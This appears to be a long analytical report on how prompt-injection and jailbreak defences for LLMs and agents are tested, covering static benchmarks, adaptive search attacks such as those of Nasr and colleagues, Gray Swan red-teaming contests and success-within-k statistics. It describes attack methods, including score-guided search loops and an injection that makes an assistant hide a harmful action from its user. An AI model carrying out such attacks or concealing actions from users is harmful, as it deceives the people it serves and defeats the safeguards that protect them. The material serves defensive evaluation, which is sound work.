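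*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models and found another large drop. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public datasets, the best result, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. A buyer comparing the two models on the public prompts alone would have preferred Alibaba's, even though IBM's did better on the new prompts.

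Nearly all the new prompts were attacks, while the public set had hundreds of harmless ones. This difference doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, because its published results imply that it caught about 90% of the public attacks and at most 36% of the new ones. The new attacks were also of a different kind, since many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company database. A guardrail that sees only this message can't tell whether the person is lying, so letting it through is arguably not an error. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set, and the drop is too large to be chance, but the new prompts' unfamiliarity and difficulty may both have contributed. Young accepts that the study can't prove that the models had trained on the public prompts.

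### Tests of other companies' guardrails

A test can have a commercial purpose even when its author has no product in the ranking. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compares the guardrails of three large cloud platforms, which it doesn't name. It comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and advertises them in the article. For the test, finished before 10 March 2025, the researchers used the same LLM on all three platforms and turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting. The test set had 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 public jailbreaks that had worked before.

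| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (93%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, and 95 of its 131 false alarms were maths questions. A test with only attacks would have ranked Platform 3 first. Some of Unit 42's counts don't agree, which is a reason not to rely on small differences. For Platform 1, the article reports 65 jailbreaks blocked and 51 missed, which leaves seven unaccounted for.

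*When Model Guardrails Break* (Suisa and Oxenberg, 2026) tested AprielGuard, a free guardrail model from ServiceNow, using only attacks. Suisa and Oxenberg work for Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They used a program to disguise basic malicious prompts in various ways, producing about 1,500 attacks. AprielGuard caught 883 and missed the other 42.2%. The researchers did not connect the guardrail to an LLM, so the 42.2% is a pass guardrail rate, not an attack success rate.

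The article reports no false positive rate, so a reader can't tell whether AprielGuard missed so many attacks because it is a weak detector or because it was set to avoid flagging harmless prompts. It's also unclear which attacks it missed most often. AprielGuard detected between 81.7% and 100% of the attacks in each of the five disguises with published results, such as Morse code, but only 57.8% of attacks overall, so it must have done much worse on attacks outside those five groups. The article also counts 1,014 bypasses of custom policy rules, although only about 645 attacks got through. One attack may have broken several rules, but Suisa and Oxenberg don't explain the difference.

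### What a sales demonstration leaves out

A sales demonstration is often a very small static test in which the seller chooses the attacks. If a guardrail blocks all 20 attacks in a demonstration, its miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit assumes that the 20 are a random sample of the attacks the buyer will face, but a seller can easily pick familiar ones, perhaps from a dataset used to train the product.

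A demonstration that shows only the final answers may not reveal what the guardrail contributed. In Unit 42's test, the LLM itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, so most of these attacks would have failed even with the guardrail switched off. The buyer should ask to see the guardrail's own verdict on each input.

Test sets usually lack the buyer's own documents too. Goehausen and Sousa say their public datasets cover legal contracts, clinical notes and financial filings poorly. The datasets also contain few documents longer than about 8 kilobytes, or a few pages, and a supplier's contract could easily exceed that. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how classifiers perform when the subject changes. One that relied on word frequencies wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal prompts, although its detection rate did not fall. Another caught nearly all attacks in other subjects but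 only 43.5% of those involving code.

Finally, a demonstration rarely lets anyone revise a blocked attack and try again. Larger static tests don't allow this either, because their attacks stay the same whatever the product does. Fomin notes that researchers using adaptive attacks have bypassed twelve recent defences, so a high static score is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who keeps revising their attacks.

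### What static tests do well

A low score on a static test is more informative than a high one. If a guardrail, at a setting the buyer would use, misses many attacks that were not tailored to it, an attacker who adapts to it should succeed at least as often. A buyer can therefore use a cheap static test to drop weak products before paying people to attack the rest.

The comparison is fair only if every product receives the same inputs and has a similar false positive rate. Using more than one test set also helps, because the rankings can change from one set to another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that no type of detector came first on every set. Larger neural models did best overall, but a simple model based on wording remained competitive on one difficult set.

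Static tests are also good for regression checks, which show whether an update has broken something that used to work. If a guardrail misses 15 of 500 attacks before an update and 40 of the same 500 afterwards, the update probably made it worse. The test set has to stay the same for this to work, so Shire and Kim publish a digital fingerprint of each file that reveals any change. The check is also worth repeating after a model is retrained. When Shire and Kim trained the same type of classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, the threshold that gave the best F1 on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A customer who kept the old threshold with a retrained model could get very different results.

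Static tests are best suited to measuring false positives, because ordinary users aren't trying to defeat the detector. Liu compared detector rankings on two agent benchmarks and found that detectors with high false positive rates on one tended to have high rates on the other. The correlation between those rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. For rankings by detection rate, it was only 0.28.

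The harmless inputs still have to resemble the buyer's own. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 above 98% on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they had taken from public sources. Training on more harmless prompts that looked like attacks almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on the public ones. Liu recommends using the agent's own tool outputs and counting how many tasks the false alarms would stop. For the company assistant, that could mean running a few hundred ordinary contract searches and passing the results through the guardrail. If the guardrail wrongly flagged 1% of harmless results in the long run, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 independent results would be only about 5%.

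## Controlled experiments with attackers who adapt

Researchers learned how much adaptive attacks matter from image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make a classifier give the wrong label, and many groups published defences against the known ways of finding those changes. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures. A year later, they and Anish Athalye broke more defences that had done well against weaker attacks. Some of these defences had only hidden the gradient, a calculation attackers use to find which pixel changes will affect the answer most, and they stopped working once the attackers estimated it another way.

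Defences tested with adaptive attacks before publication can still fail. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study that broke thirteen such image defences. The attacker's strength therefore matters as much as whether the attacker adapts.

### Three levels of access and one search loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, brought these methods to defences for LLMs. They work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, and they define three levels of access:

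- With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can inspect its internal activity and compute gradients.
- With black-box access to scores, the attacker can send any input and see numbers with each output, such as a filter's confidence that the input is an attack.
- With black-box access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the model's text or the filter's verdict.

An attacker searching for an attack that gets past a filter may succeed if they can see its scores but fail if they see only its verdicts. Suppose the filter blocks two versions of an attack, scoring one 0.98 and the other 0.61. An attacker who sees the scores knows to keep working on the second version, while one who sees only "blocked" can't tell which is closer to getting through. A buyer can hide the scores of a hosted filter, but anyone can run a downloadable filter privately and read its scores.

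The attacks all repeat four steps: propose attempts, score them, select the best and use those to revise the next attempts. In the company assistant's case, the attacker might want a supplier's contract to make the assistant email a stranger. One LLM writes several versions of the hidden instruction, and the testers put each into the contract and run the assistant. A second LLM rates from 1 to 10 how close each version came to working. The program then shows the first LLM a selection of earlier attempts with their scores so that it can write better ones. The ratings are essential because a record of failures alone wouldn't show which attempts to build on.

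Nasr and colleagues let this search make up to 800 queries per scenario. For some defences they instead used reinforcement learning, which also trains the attacking model on its results, and ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample. They used gradients against only one defence because they consider current gradient attacks on LLMs unreliable. They also held a competition for human attackers.

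### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The experiments covered twelve defences in four families. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the instructions the model receives; Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on example attacks. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor are filters outside the model. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

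The table compares a weaker test with the adaptive attack for nine of the defences. The weaker-test results for StruQ and MetaSecAlign are those their developers reported. The others come from a fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks.

| Defence | Model it protected | Attack success rate, weaker test | Attack success rate, adaptive attack |
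|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | MetaSecAlign 70B | 4% | 99% |
| StruQ | Its own retrained model | near 0% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Itself | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |

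Jailbreaks succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers. The attack on Data Sentinel also succeeded every time.

Spotlighting's 1% is less impressive than it looks because MetaSecAlign had already been trained to resist injections, and the fixed attack succeeded against it only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%, and Model Armor did no better. Some of these defences were therefore already weak in the static test, at least on that model. PIGuard and MELON are better examples of defences that looked perfect until the attacker adapted.

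### What the filters added

An attack success rate of 90% against a model with a filter is hard to interpret without the rate for the same model with no filter. Nasr and colleagues measured both, along with the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Filter | Gemini-2.5 Pro: adaptive attack success | Gemini-2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack success | GPT-5 Mini: ordinary tasks completed |
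|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |

PIGuard gave the most protection on both models, but with Gemini it also cut the share of completed tasks almost in half. A company might accept that loss to reduce successful attacks on a bank's payment system, but probably not on a general office assistant. PromptGuard barely reduced the share of completed tasks, but it stopped almost no attacks. Protect AI's 81% attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini is higher than the rate with no filter. This probably doesn't mean that the filter helped attackers, because the researchers left out attack goals that it made impossible, and the search's results vary a lot between runs.

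As in Unit 42's test, a static score here could reflect the model's resistance to the attack rather than the filter's effectiveness, because the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter.

### How far the results carry over to real attackers

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and they made several choices that favour the attacker. They picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They gave the search program each filter's confidence score and verdict, which a real attacker may not see. They also assumed plenty of computing power, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of commodity processors can break it in a day. The success rates are therefore probably higher than casual attackers would achieve.

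Successful searches usually needed far fewer queries than the limit of 800. Against Gemini-2.5 Pro with no filter, the median successful search found its first working attack after 13 queries. The median rose to 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. Across all the models and defences tested this way, the medians ranged from 13 to 110. These figures exclude scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate the average effort. Still, an attacker who can practise on a private copy could easily make a few dozen attempts.

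The table of nine defences is not a ranking, because the tests differed. The agent tests used 80 scenarios, while the attack on StruQ only had to make a model print a chosen phrase. The twelve defences also don't represent everything available. The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the assistant commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks would necessarily fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They say such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

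The tests of MELON compared attacks made with and without knowledge of the defence's design. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text instead of the user. With Llama-3.3 70B as the protected model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON. When the attacking model had a full description of the defence, it learned to write injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore stopped some attacks, but most of MELON's failures did not depend on the attacker knowing its design.

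### Separating adaptation from persistence

The fixed attack in these comparisons got one attempt at each scenario, while the adaptive attack could make hundreds, so some of the difference must come from the extra attempts. An earlier experiment by Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation.

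They tested eight defences, including Protect AI's detector, an LLM judge, a warning in the prompt and a model retrained on attacks. They had white-box access to everything. A program added a string of text to each injection and used gradients to adjust the string until the agent was likely to obey. For detectors, the program simultaneously adjusted the string to make the detector classify the text as harmless.

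One defence, the perplexity filter, measures how unpredictable a text is, so it should catch optimised strings, which often look like gibberish. In one comparison with the filter in place, strings optimised against the undefended agent succeeded in 24% of cases on one model and 22% on the other, while strings optimised with the filter in mind succeeded in 76% and 61%. Both kinds of string came from computer optimisation, so most of the increase probably came from taking the defence into account. Taking the defence into account also raised success against one that paraphrased the untrusted text, from 53% to 79% on the first model and from 8% to 54% on the second.

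Adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. The original injections, with no optimised string and no defence in place, had succeeded in 56% of cases on the first model and 9% on the second. The Protect AI detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on one model and 10% on the other.

Zhan and colleagues used 100 test cases and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and tested only six of the defences on Llama3-8B. They didn't combine defences or measure how often the defences disrupted ordinary use. Their method is also hard to use against a hosted product, since it requires access to the internal workings of both the agent and the detector. The experiment is good evidence that adaptation matters, but its 50% figure shouldn't be applied to current commercial systems.

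### An attacker with six revisions and no inside information

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. It saw only how often each planted injection succeeded, which a thief could learn by counting the payments that arrive. It did not know which defence was present, what the user would ask or what score the filter gave. An LLM then had six chances to write a better injection. They tested ten defences this way on five models.

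PIGuard blocked every fixed attack. Under the adaptive attack, the success rate against it rose to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, but only to 4.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The rate against Protect AI with GPT-4o-mini rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. These rates are much lower than the 71% and 90% that Nasr and colleagues found on Gemini-2.5 Pro, though the models, scenarios and counting rules differ. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still stopped close to half of the attacks that would have worked. Both defences also reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

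The choice of attack program made a large difference even with the same number of queries. The best of four earlier programs reached 18.1% against PIGuard, ten percentage points below the new one. Testing with only the older programs would have made PIGuard look noticeably safer.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more decisions to the assistant. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against PIGuard was 17.3% when the user specified both the action and its details, and 54.2% when the user told the assistant to do whatever a document said, such as working through a to-do list. In the second case, the user has already asked the assistant to follow the document, so an attacker doesn't need to write anything that looks like an instruction to override the user, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little to detect. For the company assistant, "send Marco the delivery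 dates" would be a safer request than "deal with whatever this supplier needs".

### Checks on actions

Defences that restrict what the agent may do resisted attacks better in the same experiment. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, let 7.7% of adaptive attacks succeed on GPT-4o-mini and reduced completion of ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. As with Microsoft's recipient check, attackers gain little by rewording an injection if the rules are right.

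Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also tested Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on this type of defence. Their adaptive attack targeted Progent's weakest point, the LLM that writes and updates its permissions. On a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

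That last figure partly reflects a weak attacker, so it is less reassuring than it looks. A competent adaptive attacker should do at least as well as a fixed one, because they can always go back to the original attack. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template, and they suspect that disguising the malicious action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They don't claim to have settled whether Progent would withstand a stronger attack. In their test, Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

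### Guarding a known secret

The strongest result for any defence comes from an April 2026 experiment by Deep, Emmons and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for verifying AI systems and that the article recommends for that purpose. The team put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's hidden instructions. An attacking LLM tried to extract them by chatting with it. The LLM sent ten attacks per round and used the five most successful to shape the next round.

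The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They scored each response from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. In the first 25 rounds, no configuration with a defence reached 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets. Five defences failed by this measure in longer runs, so a 25-round test would have missed all five failures. A filter on the user's input failed in round 39, after about 390 attacks, while the most durable of the five lasted until round 277. The failures came suddenly, after many rounds with scores close to zero.

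Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter was ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran each of the two three times, with 5,000 attacks per run. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

The output filter's task was much easier than detecting prompt injections. The filter was given the exact text to search for, every response had to pass through it before reaching the user, and it didn't have to infer anyone's intent. According to the theorem by Amer, Kinczel and Long, a program can also perfectly enforce a ban on listed phrases. An injection detector has no such list, because the same sentence in a contract can be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants.

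The researchers' method of measuring leaks made a score of zero even easier to achieve. Their scoring program searched for exact matches of the secrets, the name and the phrases, ignoring only capitalization. The filter blocked responses that contained the same kinds of text. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in a disguised form, such as with its letters reordered, both could have missed it. The experiment therefore shows that the filter reliably stopped exact copies, but it doesn't rule out that information about the secrets escaped in other forms.

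The comparison with model-based defences is also closer than the main conclusion suggests. When Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from the configuration that combined all the defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. The highest score was 0.1, which is too low to include even one complete secret, so the remaining layers had kept every secret from leaking in full.

A company could use the same type of output filter to keep its assistant from leaking a known password or customer number. The filter would have to check emails and other tool calls as well as chat responses, since an attacker could get the assistant to send the secret through any of them. It would be safer still to keep passwords out of the model's instructions, as the researchers also advise.

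### How strong was the attacker?

By late 2026, developers of new defences often ran adaptive tests themselves. *GuardrailAgent*, for example, reports good results against two adaptive attacks. The system compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaking. If the prompt passes, it checks the model's response against about 900 examples of harmful ones. In the main test, with the small model ChatGLM3-6B, the system detected 93.9% of jailbreaks.

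For the first adaptive test, the developers added five standard injection texts to the jailbreaks to try to confuse the part of the system that checks prompts. Nobody revised these texts in response to the system's behaviour, so this was a static test with new material. The most effective addition raised the share of jailbreaks that this part missed from 6.9% to 14.1%. The developers found no reliable way to manipulate the system's decisions and attribute the extra misses to the added text obscuring the jailbreak, but a missed jailbreak helps an attacker whatever the cause.

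The second test was closer to an adaptive attack. A program replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt no longer resembled the stored examples. This got 232 prompts past the comparison with known jailbreaks, but only 48 of them got past the whole prompt check, and 20 of those produced a harmful response. More of the original prompts, about 70 (4.9%), had produced one.

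As in the Progent test, the adapted attack did worse than the original. The program swapped synonyms to lower one component's similarity score and stopped once the score was low enough. It did not use the complete system's verdict or check along the way whether the prompt still worked as a jailbreak. A stronger attacker would have used both signals and kept any original prompt that already worked. The test shows that swapping synonyms is a poor way to attack this system, but it does not show what a search like that of Nasr and colleagues would achieve.

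Two of the attack methods in the main results, PAIR and TAP, repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to the target model, though not in response to the guardrail. The system detected only 70% to 77% of PAIR's prompts and 78% to 91% of TAP's, even though its stored papers described both methods. It detected every prompt from several methods that use fixed templates. The system's weak point seems to be varied wording, which an adaptive attacker would produce a lot of.

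*RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist injections, is more cautious in a similar situation. It tried a published program that learns to attack by trial and error, but for most combinations of model and defence, the program never received any reward and so had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

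Testing a full set of detectors with attacks adapted to only one of them can also make a product look safer than it is. Munirathinam (2026), *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports an independent developer's tests of his own open-source tool. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before an informed attacker adapted to it, and none of the 20 afterwards. In a separate test, 20 attacks tailored to a different detector all evaded it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. However, the sample was small, and nobody had adapted those attacks to the full set.

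### Better models make better attackers

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly measured the effect of attacker strength in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They had 16 AI agents work together on each attack. The agents shared notes and could see the best attempts so far, with up to 320 attempts in total. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The calls were mostly harmless in themselves, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous action.

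The table shows how many scenarios each defending model resisted for the first 150 attempts. The columns differ only in the model behind the attacking agents.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

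A test using only the weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. The strongest attacker broke Argon in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when allowed all 320 attempts. With the same number of attempts, it broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90% of scenarios.

In these tests, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the guardrails outside the Gemini models, so the figures describe the models, not Google's complete products. They left those defences on in a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which used 80 AgentDojo scenarios and a different attacking model, GLM-5.3. The attacking agents succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, compared with 2 for an existing open-source attack program. The scenarios and budgets differ too much between the tests to show how much of the improvement came from the guardrails.

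These results mean a guardrail's score on an adaptive test can become out of date even if the vendor changes nothing, because next year's attackers will have better models. Reports should therefore name the model that carried out the attacks when they describe the attack budget.

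## Human attackers: competitions, bounties and success over repeated attempts

In 2025, people were still better than programs at finding attacks on AI systems. Alongside their automated experiments, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked ten models and five defences. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search program tried, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

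Much of the human advantage came from the number of people trying. Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the program had only one run at it. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two, so a typical participant was probably no better than the program. The program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, whereas a crowd keeps bringing new ideas and needs only one of them to work.

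A small team of specialists can also find attacks that a benchmark lacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an exercise with the UK AI Security Institute in which testers wrote new injections for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known ones well. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the best new one worked 81% of the time. The testers developed their attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the increase did not come from tailoring an attack to each task.

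These experiments are old for this field. The attacking agents that Kurakin and colleagues built in 2026 were much stronger than the 2025 search program, so human attackers may have lost some of their lead over automated ones.

### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs the largest public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make simulated assistants break their own rules, for instance by getting one to show a patient someone else's medical records. They could type the attack into the chat or plant it in material the assistant would read.

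A second contest, in late 2025, allowed only planted attacks and made success harder. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

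| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |

About one attempt in 30 succeeded in each contest, and attackers broke every model. In the spring contest, they got every model to commit every type of violation the organizers asked for. Attacks planted in material the assistant read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. A company that tests its assistant only through the chat window is therefore probably testing the harder route for attackers.

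In the second contest, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude in 13. The research team included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among those tested, but participants saw only invented model names, so they couldn't favour or avoid a particular company.

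CAISI helped analyse the same data and discusses it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It values such contests because they find new attacks, which are needed now that the better models resist the known ones in static tests. It also notes that attacks found on robust models tended to work on weaker models, but not the other way round. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that collects its test attacks on a weak model may therefore learn little about how its product would do against someone who practised on a robust one.

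Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty that Reflection co-sponsored with other developers. The bounty covered prompt injection against agents in the form companies deploy.

### What prizes, rules and feedback do to the results

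Contestants work for the prizes, so the scoring rules affect what the organisers find. In the competition held by Nasr and colleagues, the first prize was $8,000, and the shortest working attack on each challenge earned $200, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one. Longer attacks also earned fewer points. Anyone who had found a working attack therefore had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each version that worked counted as another success.

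On Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 32.5% succeeded with Protect AI's detector in place. A detector that only blocks things shouldn't make attacks easier, so the gap more likely arose because different people attempted the two versions, or because they reused on one version what they had learned on the other. Contest organisers can't make everyone put the same effort into every target, so the success rate per submission is a poor measure of how much a filter helps.

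Gray Swan's spring contest awarded prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Such prizes encourage people to reuse a good idea widely. In the later contest, one template that presented the task as a simulation worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all the attacks based on it. Three of the other four most general templates also came from one person each. The models might have looked considerably safer if those four people had not taken part.

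Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so successful variations on one idea each counted separately. The steady rise therefore shows that further attempts kept succeeding, though participants may have been exploiting the same weaknesses repeatedly.

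When a product enters a contest can also affect its results. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring contest late, after participants had practised on other models, which may have raised the success rate against it. A company that enters its product in the last week of a contest faces better-prepared attackers than one that enters in the first.

The late-2025 contest also gave attackers more information than they would usually have. They saw the conversation leading up to the attack, knew which action the assistant had to take, and could read its response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. An attacker who plants a sentence in a supplier's contract normally sees none of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. The extra information supports that claim, but the rates are averages over beginners and experts, and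 an expert with the same information would do better than the average.

A bounty offers payment for successful attacks on a particular system. Its advantage over replaying old attacks is that people work on the current version and can adapt to its responses. Anthropic had run live bounties on earlier models but was still setting one up for Claude Opus 5 when it published the system card, the report on the model's testing. The card's prompt-injection results therefore include none from a live bounty on Opus 5.

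### Success within k attempts

An attacker may need only one success, so developers increasingly report the chance that at least one of k attempts works. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 uses a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, spread over 28 scenarios. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

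If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, the repeated-attempts formula would give a much higher figure for 15:

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 38%

The measured figure is about half of that, probably because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 14% chance of success in 22 of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 78. The average success rate for one attempt is then 3.1%. After 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has probably broken 20 of the 22 weak ones, or 20% of the total, and further attempts can add only the last two. Real scenarios don't divide so neatly, but any large difference in difficulty has the same effect.

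Another test in the same card shows how much an attacker's success rate can vary between scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios to hijack Opus 5 while it was operating a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The average success rate was 0.54%, but the rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

The gap between the formula and the measurements tends to widen with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. CAISI repeated each of five attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The table compares these measurements with the success rates expected if attempts were independent. The tests differ, so the table is not a ranking of the models.

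| Model attacked | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Measured success within all attempts | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% |

CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates varied widely. An average over these tasks does not show that variation or how much damage each task could do. CAISI singles out a task in which the assistant downloads and runs a malicious program, because it often succeeded and would let an attacker do almost anything else. A buyer should ask for the results of each task, or at least the share of tasks in which at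 least one attempt succeeded.

A success rate within 15 attempts can also give a misleading idea of the attacker. People wrote the attacks in Anthropic's benchmark earlier, mostly against other models, and nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 responded. The benchmark is therefore a static test, though with better attacks than most. A person who learned from each failure might do more damage in 15 tries.

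Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the choice of attacks matters. Gray Swan's updated benchmark covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The new material is probably the main reason, although some requests also now went to an older model when a safety classifier flagged them. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

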